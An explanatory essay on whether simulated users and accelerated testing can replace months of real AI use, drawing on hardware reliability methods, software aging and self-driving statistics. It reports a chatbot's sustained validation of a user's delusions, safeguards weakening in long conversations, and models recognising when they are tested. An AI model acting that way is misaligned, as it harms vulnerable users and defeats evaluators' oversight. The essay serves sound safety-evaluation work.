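# Whether simulated users and accelerated testing can replace months of real-world use of an AI system

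## What months of real use contain, and what it would mean to compress them

Before a company releases an AI system such as a chatbot, its own staff and sometimes outside organisations test it, usually for days or weeks. The public then uses it for months or years, and some faults or harms are noticed only then. Developers have a few ways to look for these slow-surfacing failures before release. They can have a language model play the human side of a conversation (a simulated user) and let the exchange run until it is as long as months of one person's use (a long rollout). They can take the opening part of real past conversations and study how an unreleased model replies (conversation replay). Or they can borrow accelerated life testing from hardware engineers, who run a product at higher use or stress than normal and calculate from the failures how long it would last in ordinary use. How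 well these methods can replace months of real use depends on what those months contain.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe during a long exchange with OpenAI's ChatGPT that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that ChatGPT encouraged Brooks for nearly a month and that the transcript ran to over a million words, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Brooks spent about 300 hours on the exchange and broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

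### What builds up over a month

To catch this in advance, OpenAI would have had to reproduce whatever the month of use provided. At least four things accumulate over months of use: exposure, the state of the conversation, change in the person, and change in the world around them. Testers can speed up some of these much more than others.

Exposure is the amount of use a system has had, and it makes more sense to count it in messages, conversations or tasks than in days. A fault that affects one message in 200,000 probably won't appear in a tester's first thousand messages, but it will appear almost at once in a popular product. To get exposure sooner, a developer needs many messages like the ones people really send and a way to detect failures among them. Nobody can read that many messages, so developers usually use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores conversations for a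 given fault.

A chatbot's reply also depends on the text that came before it and, in many products, on notes kept from earlier sessions, so the thousandth message of one conversation is a different test from a thousand opening messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows, or such messages may keep people talking, and it isn't possible to tell which from the logs alone. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that gives more support to the first explanation. In that test, which covered suicide and self-harm over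 40 turns, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was more consistent.

A machine can build up this kind of state quickly. The turns have to come in order, since each depends on the last, but neither side needs breaks. Two language models that together write 50 words a second would produce a million words in under six hours. The user's half of the text is the hard part to simulate. A simulated user normally works from a persona, a written description of the history, traits and aims it should act out, and real users do things that a persona's author may not think of. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality in spite of the safeguards, then carried the state from one conversation to the next by pasting in the message,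 revising it along the way.

People's habits, trust, skills, beliefs and feelings also change as they keep using a system, a process called human adaptation. Morrin, a clinician making an argument rather than reporting an experiment, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Some of the harm, such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, leaves no unsafe text in the transcript. Two users can also write much the same words in very different states of mind, so even a perfect copy of the transcript would leave out part of what happened. To capture these changes before release, a developer needs either real people, who change at their own pace, or a simulated user that changes over weeks as a person would, including in response to events outside the chat. For example, a simulation of only Brooks and ChatGPT would omit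 Gemini's part in Brooks's recovery.

People find new uses for a system, companies connect it to new tools, and the mix of conversations moves away from what the developer tested. This gap between the situations in testing and those in use is called a distribution shift, and it can change a model's failure rate even when the model stays the same. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude are "affective" (emotional support, advice, companionship). Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails in one affective conversation in 10,000 and in one other conversation in a million. Its overall rate is then about 4 failures per million conversations. If the affective share grows to 10%, the rate rises to about 11 per million. Predicting this increase would require a forecast of what people will be doing with the system a year from now, because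 more tests on today's mix would not reveal it.

### Why a count compresses and a month does not

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this chance falls to 5% at *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Conversely, after *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, because a complication nobody has seen yet may still have a substantial probability.

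OpenAI estimates that the rarest behaviour its version of conversation replay, Deployment Simulation, can be expected to measure occurs in roughly 1 in 200,000 messages. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 600,000 trials in which the behaviour never appears. One person would take a long time to produce that many, but a data centre running a thousand copies of the model, each handling one trial about every two and a half minutes, could finish in a day.

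That figure depends on two conditions that testers can easily overlook. The first is that the judge model catches the failures. If it misses half of them, the developer needs 1.2 million trials for the same assurance. The second is that the trials are independent, which messages in one conversation are not. Suppose some harm never occurred in a log as large as the one above, with nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. If each message counts as a trial, the upper bound on the harm's rate is under 1 in 100,000. But if the harm is something that happens to a person, the sample size is 19, and the exact version of the calculation gives an upper bound of about 15% of people.

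Running tests in parallel can't shorten one person's month of use. A thousand machines can share a set of trials by running 600 each, but they can't divide Allan Brooks's month into 43-minute pieces and run them all at once. A developer who recruited a thousand volunteers would collect a thousand person-months of evidence, but would still have to wait a month for it.

The other way to save time is to use the system more intensively. Accelerated life testing depends on an acceleration factor, the number by which a test divides the time to failure, so a factor of 14 turns 14 months into one. Brooks's use was already intense, at 300 hours in about three weeks, or about 14 hours a day. Someone who chats for half an hour a day would need twenty months to reach the same total. Whether that person would end up near where Brooks did depends on how people respond to such different schedules, which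 can't be worked out from total hours alone.

### Finding a failure, estimating it, ruling it out

How much of this matters depends on what a test is for. Developers run tests to discover a failure mode (one particular way a system fails, with its own cause), to estimate how often it will occur, or to show that it is absent, and these purposes place quite different demands on a test.

Finding a failure demands the least of a test, because one clear instance is enough and the tester can look wherever trouble seems most likely, using odd personas and extreme requests. Even a failure that surfaces slowly may leave traces that a quick test can pick up. Adler examined the transcript of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT using OpenAI's own safety tools, which repeatedly flagged individual ChatGPT messages. The excessive validation that fed Brooks's spiral was visible in single messages, even though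 the spiral took weeks.

Estimating how often a failure occurs takes a larger sample than finding it once, and the sample has to resemble real use. A tester who wants a standard error of about 20% has to observe around 25 failures, which means five million messages if the failure occurs once in 200,000. The simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens with real people in the same task, directly distorts such an estimate. A simulated user who is twice as pushy as real customers may still uncover a genuine fault, but the fault's frequency in testing will differ from its frequency after release.

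Showing that a fault is absent is even harder, because no number of clean trials brings the upper bound on its rate to zero, and the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. At a hundred million messages a day, a fault with a rate just under 1 in 200,000 would still occur nearly 500 times a day.

OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes two intertwined goals for evaluations before release: to stress-test a model in situations that real traffic would almost never produce, and to gain a general understanding of its undesired behaviour. Neither goal amounts to proving that a fault is absent. The second goal includes both discovering new faults and predicting how often they will occur, and OpenAI recommends its replay method for this goal when the risks are not extremely rare. It still considers traditional evaluations crucial for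 stress-testing.

### Testing time in 2026

The question has become more pressing because testers have little time with new models before release. Axios reported in July 2026, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks. The blogger miclchen compiled access times from public documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model doing much of the research. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The listed times don't decline steadily, since the evaluation group METR had seven days with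 GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Many developers publish no figure.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities and usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Twenty business days is four weeks, about the length of Brooks's spiral, so a tester who spent them following one volunteer through a similar period would have no time left to study the result.

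Restricted access can slow even the part that compresses well. Outside testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on requests, Axios reported. If the cap were 60 requests a minute, the 600,000 trials would take about a week. Developers face time pressure too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model under such pressure to debug the infrastructure that evaluated it. More models now also show evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognise a test, which makes a result that shows no problems harder to interpret.

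Some of this was changing by the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and a month later Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a plan for six evaluators to work inside OpenAI for four months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory minimum test period before a company may use a new model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. annawang expects the necessary time to grow because problems with memory, long tasks and swarms of agents are harder to bring out quickly. These arrangements would give evaluators more time with models in development and with a company's internal use of them, but months of public use would still begin only at release.

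There are three main views on whether testing can replace months of use. The first is that developers can compress the time, because failures that surface slowly depend mostly on how much the system is used and the state a conversation has reached, and machines can reproduce both in days. The second is that effects on people can't be hurried, because people take time to change. The third is that developers should use both methods, with simulation to find faults in the system and slower studies of real people to measure its effects on them.

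## How accelerated life testing works and when its forecasts hold

The strongest precedent for fitting months of use into days of testing is in hardware, where engineers have worked this way for decades. *Achieving Product Reliability* (Doganaksoy, Meeker and Hahn, 2021) notes that a manufacturer may have three years to show that a product will run for ten. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test components that will be in service for 10 or 15 years. Few units would fail in that time under normal conditions, so engineers make them fail sooner and use the results to estimate how long units would last in normal use.

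Accelerated testing is widely used. Nelson's handbook *Accelerated Testing* (1990), which draws mostly on his consulting for General Electric and other companies, lists applications from semiconductors and tyres to drugs and the browning of white wine. In one of the simplest, engineers heat concrete for a few hours to predict its strength after 28 days of curing.

### Four ways to make a product fail sooner

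Escobar and Meeker describe four ways to accelerate a life test. The simplest is to use the product more often, which suits products that are normally switched off most of the time. In their example, a washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. At 112 loads a week, or 16 a day, the median life falls to roughly 10 months. Such a test can give useful results within weeks, before half the bearings have failed, because engineers can use the earliest failures to learn about the rest.

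More intense radiation can also speed up testing. Ultraviolet light degrades epoxies and PVC, and gamma rays degrade the electrical insulation in nuclear power plants. A stronger source can deliver years' worth of this radiation in a much shorter time.

Engineers can also speed up the ageing itself by using heat and humidity to accelerate chemical processes, such as the weakening of an adhesive bond or the growth of a conducting filament across an insulator until it causes a short circuit.

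The remaining method is to raise the stress, for example with a higher voltage, more pressure or wider temperature swings. A unit fails when its strength drops below the load on it, so a heavier load makes it fail sooner even if it weakens no faster. Some variables accelerate failure in two of these ways at once. A higher voltage can speed up an electrochemical reaction and also increase the load. Engineers may then not know enough physics to work out how much time they have saved.

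### From test time to real time

The basic model is

T(x) = T(use) / AF(x)

where x stands for the test conditions, T(x) is the time to failure under those conditions, T(use) is the time to failure in normal use, and AF(x) is the acceleration factor. For the bearing, AF is 112/8 = 14.

Individual bearings fail at different times, so T is a distribution of lifetimes, and the model shortens all of them by the same factor. If 1% of bearings would fail within 28 months of normal use, 1% should fail within 2 months of the test. The model can be partly checked, because changing the test conditions should shift the distribution on a logarithmic time scale without stretching it. If lifetimes on that scale are much more spread out at one stress level than at another, no single factor converts one distribution into the other. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, draws this lesson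 from a test of integrated circuits. To find out how long the circuits would last at 100°C, the testers ran 50 at each of five temperatures from 150°C to 300°C, and saw failures only at the top two.

When a test raises the use rate, the acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates, provided that the number of cycles to failure doesn't depend on how quickly the cycles come. Engineers call this condition reciprocity. It held approximately in a test of electrical insulation that Escobar and Meeker cite, where raising the frequency of the voltage from 60 to 412 cycles a second shortened life by a factor of about 6.9, the ratio of the frequencies. It would fail for a toaster that had no time to cool between slices, because heat would build up and cause extra damage, and the test would underestimate the toaster's life. A test can also overestimate life, as it would for some parts of copying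 machines, which last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

When the rate does matter, engineers often correct for it by raising the ratio to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates. If p were 0.8 for the washing machine bearing, the factor would be about 8 instead of 14, and a median of 10 months in the test would mean about 7 years in the home instead of 12.

Products also deteriorate while nobody is using them. A washing machine that runs 16 loads a day completes 12 years of laundry in 10 months, but it has hardly begun to rust from standing in a damp room. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos count the neglect of idle time among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

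For heat, the usual formula goes back to the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who found it by observation in the late 1800s:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here T_use and T_test are temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, which in a simple one-step reaction is the minimum energy the reaction needs to occur. In most products the failure involves several steps, and Ea is a single number that engineers hope will summarise all of them across the relevant temperatures. The higher the activation energy, the more a reaction speeds up when the temperature rises.

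Suppose a component runs at 55°C (328.15 K) in use and at 125°C (398.15 K) in the test. The difference between the reciprocals of the kelvin temperatures, divided by k, is about 6.22 per electronvolt. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the exponent is 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78. With 0.5 electronvolts, the exponent is 3.11 and the factor is about 22. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore represents about 9 years of use in the first case and about 2.6 years in the second. Even if the hardware, oven and results are identical, the estimates differ because the engineers assume different activation energies, based on what they believe about the failure mechanism.

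Differences of this size occur in practice. Escobar and Meeker describe an adhesive-bonded electrical component that engineers planned to test at 120°C for use at 50°C. Experience with the product put the activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts, so the acceleration factor could be anywhere from 13 to 46. The choice of formula often matters less. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, replacing the Arrhenius equation with Henry Eyring's more theoretical alternative raised the factor by 19%, and they think even this overstates the practical difference.

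Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. If the Arrhenius formula holds, the logarithm of lifetime plotted against the reciprocal of temperature forms a straight line, and its slope gives the activation energy. In a test of an electronic device meant for use at 10°C, none of the 30 units at 10°C failed, but 10 of the 100 at 40°C did, as did nearly half of the 20 at 60°C and 14 of the 15 at 80°C. Most of the units were tested at 40°C, where failures are rarer but the conditions are closer to real use. Meeker and colleagues also list dividing the units equally between temperatures as a pitfall.

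R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". By that standard, a factor of 22 is doubtful and 78 is even more doubtful. Yet Escobar and Meeker work through an example with an Arrhenius factor of 491, for the metal wiring in an electronic device, so practice doesn't follow Evans very closely. A large factor is probably easier to defend for one well-studied reaction than for a whole product, but even then a small error in the activation energy causes a large error in the forecast lifetime.

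Instead of waiting for failures, testers can sometimes measure damage as it builds up, such as the growth of a crack or the drift of a resistor's value. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on the reliability of US defence systems, these degradation tests often provide more information from the same number of units. But the measured damage must be what leads to the failure, and some systems show no degradation before they suddenly stop working.

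### Tests that forecast and tests that search

Engineers use the term "accelerated test" for two different activities. A quantitative test forecasts lifetimes. The engineers usually know the failure mode in advance, have some theory or long experience of how it responds to the stress, and use the equations above. A qualitative test looks for weaknesses in a design and doesn't use these equations.

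The best-known qualitative test is highly accelerated life testing (HALT). Engineers expose a prototype to increasing heat and vibration, and to rapid temperature swings, until something breaks. They look for the root cause, judge whether the same failure could happen in normal use, and change the design if it could. The National Research Council notes that HALT usually leaves out humidity because moisture takes a long time to show its effect. HALT can therefore miss failures that develop slowly.

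HALT can find faults that matter to customers. Electronic Design's *Test-In Quality With HALT* reports that engineers testing a motor controller for Otis elevators saw three of the four most common types of field failure but missed the fourth. The three they saw had caused more than half of the field failures in earlier versions of the controller. This example covers one product and comes from a trade magazine article that favours the method, but a comparison with field failures is the right kind of evidence.

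The opposite mistake is to take every failure in such a test seriously. Escobar and Meeker describe a case from Nelson's handbook in which a company made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that high stress had induced and that would never have occurred in actual use. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, warns that very harsh exploratory tests are highly likely to produce irrelevant failures. It recommends using them to list possible failure modes, then testing those modes more precisely to see which are real problems.

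HALT results can't be used to predict a product's lifetime. The test is short and the stress extreme, and nobody has a model that relates failures under those conditions to life in ordinary use. Engineers also change the design in response to what they find, so the product sold differs from the one tested. People still predict life from HALT often enough that Meeker and colleagues list it among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

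### What a valid forecast needs

A forecast from a quantitative test holds only if the engineers know which failure mode they are timing, the higher stress produces that same mode, and a justified law connects the stress to the time to failure. All the ageing processes that matter in use also have to speed up together, or the engineers have to model each one separately. Meeker and Escobar warned about the dangers of extrapolation in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (1998), and the documented failures show how each condition can break down.

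A test without failures leaves the failure mode unknown. In the mid-1980s General Electric (GE) designed and tested a cheaper rotary compressor for its refrigerators. Meeker reports that the company stopped accelerated testing after a year in which no compressor failed, and that more than a million were in service by 1987. The first one failed after about a year and a half, and virtually all of them would eventually have failed early. GE replaced every compressor it could find, at a cost of more than $450 million. A year without failures could mean that the compressor was sound or that the test barely sped up the relevant kind of wear. The equation can't be used to tell which, because it requires a time to failure and no compressor had failed.

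Too much stress can introduce a different kind of failure. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at several combinations of temperature and current. A diode counted as failed when its light dropped to 60% of the starting level. None reached that level during the test, so the analysts extended each diode's downward curve to estimate when it would. At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mode appeared. Engineers at first included the measurements from that setting and got physically impossible estimates of life under normal conditions, 20°C and 20 milliamps. The analysts then excluded those measurements. In a related analysis, adding a term to the model improved its fit to the high-stress results, but the model then predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in gentle use than in the test.

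The engineers were lucky that the answers were absurd, because a new failure mode can also produce a forecast that looks reasonable. Meeker gives the example of a laminated insulating material that researchers tested at five levels of electrical stress, from about 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to estimate its life at lower levels such as 50. If a new failure mode destroys the samples quickly at the highest level, the fitted line of life against voltage becomes too steep and overestimates life in normal use. Meeker therefore fits the model both with and without the data from the highest level.

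Harsher conditions don't always reveal more faults. Porter, an engineer at the testing company Entela, describes valves that failed in one temperature range but worked well at higher and lower temperatures. A tester who used only more extreme temperatures would have missed the fault. Porter recommends applying all the stresses together in random combinations, which is a sensible way to look for faults but makes it harder to estimate how much real time the test represents.

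The law that connects stress to time is often the weakest part of a forecast. Escobar and Meeker prefer a law based on detailed physical or chemical knowledge of the failure, but they concede that engineers often lack this knowledge and rely on curves that have worked before. The test data provide very little evidence about whether the curve is right near normal conditions, where the forecast applies. Caruso and Dasgupta (1998), in *A Fundamental Overview of Accelerated-Testing Analytic Models*, caution that there are no "magic" models that estimate life simply, conveniently and accurately. Evans wrote in 1977 that a need for quick answers doesn't justify an accelerated test, even if no other method is available.

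A study of metal springs shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. The analysts wanted to know how many compressions it would take for 10% of the springs to fail at a given stroke length. They estimated 900 million cycles when they related life to the logarithm of the stroke, the usual choice for metal fatigue, but 84 million when they used the stroke itself. The data favoured the first model but didn't rule out the second. Escobar and Meeker advise deliberately varying such assumptions to see how much the answer changes. A cautious designer would have planned for the lower figure.

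In 1972, AT&T had a radical new design of lead-acid battery, and an accelerated test predicted that it would last 70 years. Meeker reports that the company installed hundreds of thousands of these batteries during the 1970s, that problems began in 1978, and that a large proportion needed replacing. It took about six years of real time to show that the prediction was wrong. Even a seven-year test would have had to speed up aging tenfold to represent 70 years, so the forecast must have relied on a great deal of extrapolation.

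Extrapolating over time can produce wrong forecasts even when the stress stays the same. In one accelerated test of 4,156 integrated circuits, 28 failed within the first 593 hours and none failed in the remaining 777. The engineers needed to know how many would have failed by 20,000 hours. If the 28 came from a small defective group that had now died out, the answer is still about 0.7%. But the Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes, also matches the total at the end of the test, and with Meeker's fitted values it gives about 1.2% by 20,000 hours. Meeker notes that testers have to wait long enough to distinguish a few units failing early from many units failing slowly.

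### When one failure hides another

The life of a product with several failure modes is even harder to forecast, because heat or voltage may speed up each mode by a different amount. For example, the component that runs at 55°C in use and at 125°C in the test might fail either by corrosion, with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, or by cracking, with an activation energy of 0.3. The acceleration factor is about 78 for corrosion but only about 6.5 for cracking. In the test, corrosion destroys the components after 1,000 hours, while cracking would have taken 3,000. The engineers see only corrosion and forecast a life of about 9 years. In normal use, the component cracks after about 19,000 hours, or 2.2 years.

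Every measurement in this example is correct, and the Arrhenius formula holds for both failures. Testing more units in the same oven wouldn't help, because they would all corrode first. The engineers would need to test at lower temperatures, where the crack could appear, or learn about it from other evidence.

One failure mode can also hide another in the statistics. Meeker describes a device designed to last 300,000 cycles that was failing in the field sooner than its makers expected. Of 30 units, 15 had failed from electrical surges, 7 had failed from wear, and 8 were still working. A single Weibull curve fitted to all the failures has a shape parameter of 0.93, and a value just below 1 means the failure rate falls slightly with age. Anyone who looked only at that curve would conclude that old units were no worse than new ones and that replacing them early was pointless. Meeker separates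 the two causes, which is the only way to see that some units were wearing out or to predict what would happen if the makers fixed the surge problem.

Outdoor products have the same difficulty on a larger scale. To predict the service life of solar equipment, NREL's engineers would have to accelerate the effects of heat, humidity, ultraviolet light and oxygen together, for many materials. A hotter chamber may speed up one reaction tenfold and another twofold. After a month, the sample would show ten months of the first reaction but only two months of the second, a combination that would never occur in a real panel.

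For these reasons, engineers mostly run accelerated life tests on materials and components. The National Research Council considers the tests most useful when one failure mode predominates and depends on a single type of stress. Whole systems rarely meet these conditions, and Meeker adds that they usually can't be accelerated as much as their parts. The National Research Council also cites accelerated life testing as an example of a technique that applies only to hardware, so anyone who wants to use its equations for software or AI has to find equivalents of a cycle, a stress and a known failure mechanism.

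## Accelerated testing of software, driving systems and language models

To adapt accelerated life testing to software, engineers need equivalents of use cycles and stress, and use cycles are easier to find. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring use in calls to an algorithm, or in miles for a self-driving car, instead of in days. A tester can then raise the use rate by making more calls a day, or by driving a car 200 miles a day instead of 20.

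Stress is harder to translate because heat and voltage act on hardware, not algorithms. Hong and colleagues propose several substitutes. Testers can give the system harder inputs, such as noisy data, images altered to mislead it or, for face recognition, pictures of identical twins. They can also inject errors into the system or put it in an environment that its training data didn't cover. To turn the results into a forecast, engineers would still need a model of the acceleration factor that links each test to normal use. Hong and colleagues call this the key step but don't supply a model.

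Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend the proposal to agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. They think the established methods still apply if engineers reinterpret three terms. Exposure may mean miles, task-hours or tool calls. Stress may mean reworded queries, unbalanced training data or malicious text planted where an agent will read it. Repair may mean retraining the model or tightening its permissions. Unlike evidence about a bearing, evidence about an AI system can become outdated whenever its developer makes such a repair or otherwise changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the documents it draws on. If a developer updates a product every few weeks, a test that lasts months will end after the version it started with has been replaced.

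For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest corrupting the memory, offering tools that the agent has no authority to use, and making components crash or return wrong values. These tests would show how performance degrades and whether the safeguards detect the fault, contain it and recover. They resemble HALT, a hardware method used to find weaknesses, not to forecast lifetimes. Pan and colleagues accept this limit and want field observations before anyone derives failure rates from recent studies of agents, most of which use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers built themselves.

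### Programs that age

Hong and colleagues doubt that testers can speed up ageing in software, because software "usually does not age". Trivedi (2021), in *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, disagrees. The state of a running program can deteriorate even though its code doesn't. In a memory leak, for example, a program reserves memory and fails to release it. One leak does no harm, but after thousands of them the program slows down or crashes. Restarting it clears the build-up without fixing the bug, so operators sometimes schedule restarts as preventive maintenance.

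Memory leaks are real failures that surface slowly, and they let engineers compare an accelerated forecast with normal running. In *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010) tested a web server. According to Trivedi's account, it was a version of Apache that leaked memory when it served dynamic pages, and leaked more when the pages were larger. They stressed the server by increasing page size, using three sizes above the normal 200 kilobytes and 21 tests in all. They counted a server process as failed when it grew past 100 megabytes, because about 30 processes of that size would fill the machine's memory.

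In the fitted model, doubling the page size cut the lifetime to about a quarter. The model predicted that the process would last about 36,500 requests at the normal page size. In the team's tests at that size, it lasted 34,400 on average, so the prediction was about 6% too long. The accelerated tests took 105,600 requests in total, compared with roughly 721,500 for the same number of tests at the normal size. The lifetimes had nearly the same spread on a logarithmic scale at all three sizes, as they should if a single acceleration factor applies.

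This test had several advantages. The engineers knew the mechanism, could measure the build-up in megabytes, and had a definite threshold for failure. The forecast lifetime was also only about four times the lifetimes in the gentlest test.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues, in *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures* (2011), extrapolated much further. They added leaks to a simulated online bookshop so that it ran out of memory within 7 to 23 minutes. They also ran the shop for 4.6 days without the added leaks, long enough to measure how fast its memory filled but not to see it fail. The added leaks used up memory between 4,600 and 13,800 times as fast as normal running did. Their model gave an average life in normal use of 24 days if lifetimes followed a lognormal distribution and 10 days if they followed a Weibull distribution, although both distributions fitted the short runs almost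 equally well.

A third, cruder estimate assumes that lifetime is inversely proportional to the leak rate. The gentlest runs lasted about 20 minutes at 4,600 times the normal leak rate, so the shop would last about 63 days at the normal rate. The fitted models predict a shorter lifetime because they estimate a slightly different power of the leak rate, which changes the prediction greatly when the rates differ by a factor of thousands. The experiment recorded no failure in normal running, so it can't show which of the three figures is closest. Zhao and colleagues also note that software engineering has no standard set of accelerating stresses, so testers have to find a suitable one by experiment.

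Measuring damage as it builds up can save even more time than waiting for failures. Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, did this for a web server and cut experimental time by a factor of about 685. But a result for one configuration may not carry over to another. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) describes tests that put phones under heavy load for several hours at a time. Testing every combination of apps, vendors and versions would have taken too long, so the researchers designed a plan to find the factors that mattered most. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), memory use grew steadily in every AI-written application tested, though such a trend doesn't prove ageing by itself.

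### Why road tests take too long

Accelerated testing for AI is best developed in driving, largely because researchers could calculate early on how impractical ordinary testing would be. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the US death rate at about one per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, also from RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe. Their calculation used the more exact rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

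The answer comes from using the 3/*n* rule in reverse, with each mile as an independent trial and 2.996 as the more exact value that the rule rounds to 3. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive this far without a death:

*n* ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers, assuming nobody dies during the test. If one person died, meeting the same standard would take about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% either way would require observing roughly 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before these cars go on sale.

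Hong and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative that also counts evidence from before the road test, which can reduce the miles needed if the earlier evidence is sound. Another option is to count events that are more frequent than deaths. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a car left autonomous mode) from public-road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements (224) but the lowest rate (0.083 per thousand miles), while Zoox had 58 at a rate of 0.593. The rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, while Waymo's small decline could have been due to chance.

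Disengagements happen often enough to show a trend within two years, but they don't measure crashes directly. A car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over, and a cautious safety driver may take over when there is no danger. To forecast deaths from this trend, an analyst would need to know how the disengagement rate relates to the death rate.

### Testing the dangerous moments more often

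Most miles are uneventful and reveal very little about how a car handles danger. Importance sampling saves time by testing rare, dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then correcting for the difference. Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of situation *x* in real use, *q*(*x*) its frequency in the test, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the system fails in it. The overall failure rate is

Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

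The two sides are equal because *q*(*x*) cancels out. In practice, the tester weights each failure by *p*/*q*, adds up the weights and divides by the number of trials.

Suppose a system meets a certain situation once in 10,000 uses and fails in 2% of those cases. The situation then causes 2 failures per million uses (0.0001 × 0.02). A tester would need about 12.5 million ordinary uses to see 25 such failures, but only about 1,250 uses if they set up the situation every time, so the test is 10,000 times as fast.

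Unlike testing in a hotter oven, this test needs no law relating stress to lifetime. The system faces the same situation as in real use, with the same chance of failure, and only the frequency differs. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the situation's frequency in the test to its frequency in real use. The tester chooses the first but must estimate the second from data, and any error in that estimate carries over to the estimated failure rate. If the situation actually occurs once in 1,000 uses, the true rate is 20 failures per million uses.

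Ordinary situations still affect the estimate. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 trials of the rare situation and 1,000 of everything else. Each failure in the rare situation has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and 20 of them produce the correct estimate of 2 per million. But a failure in an ordinary trial has a weight of about 2, so one would raise the estimate by 1,000 per million. A thousand ordinary trials without a failure can't rule out failures at a rate of a few per million, and a danger that never appears in the test adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road. The method therefore gives a precise estimate for dangers the tester already knows about, but the tester needs other evidence that the rest of the system's use is safe.

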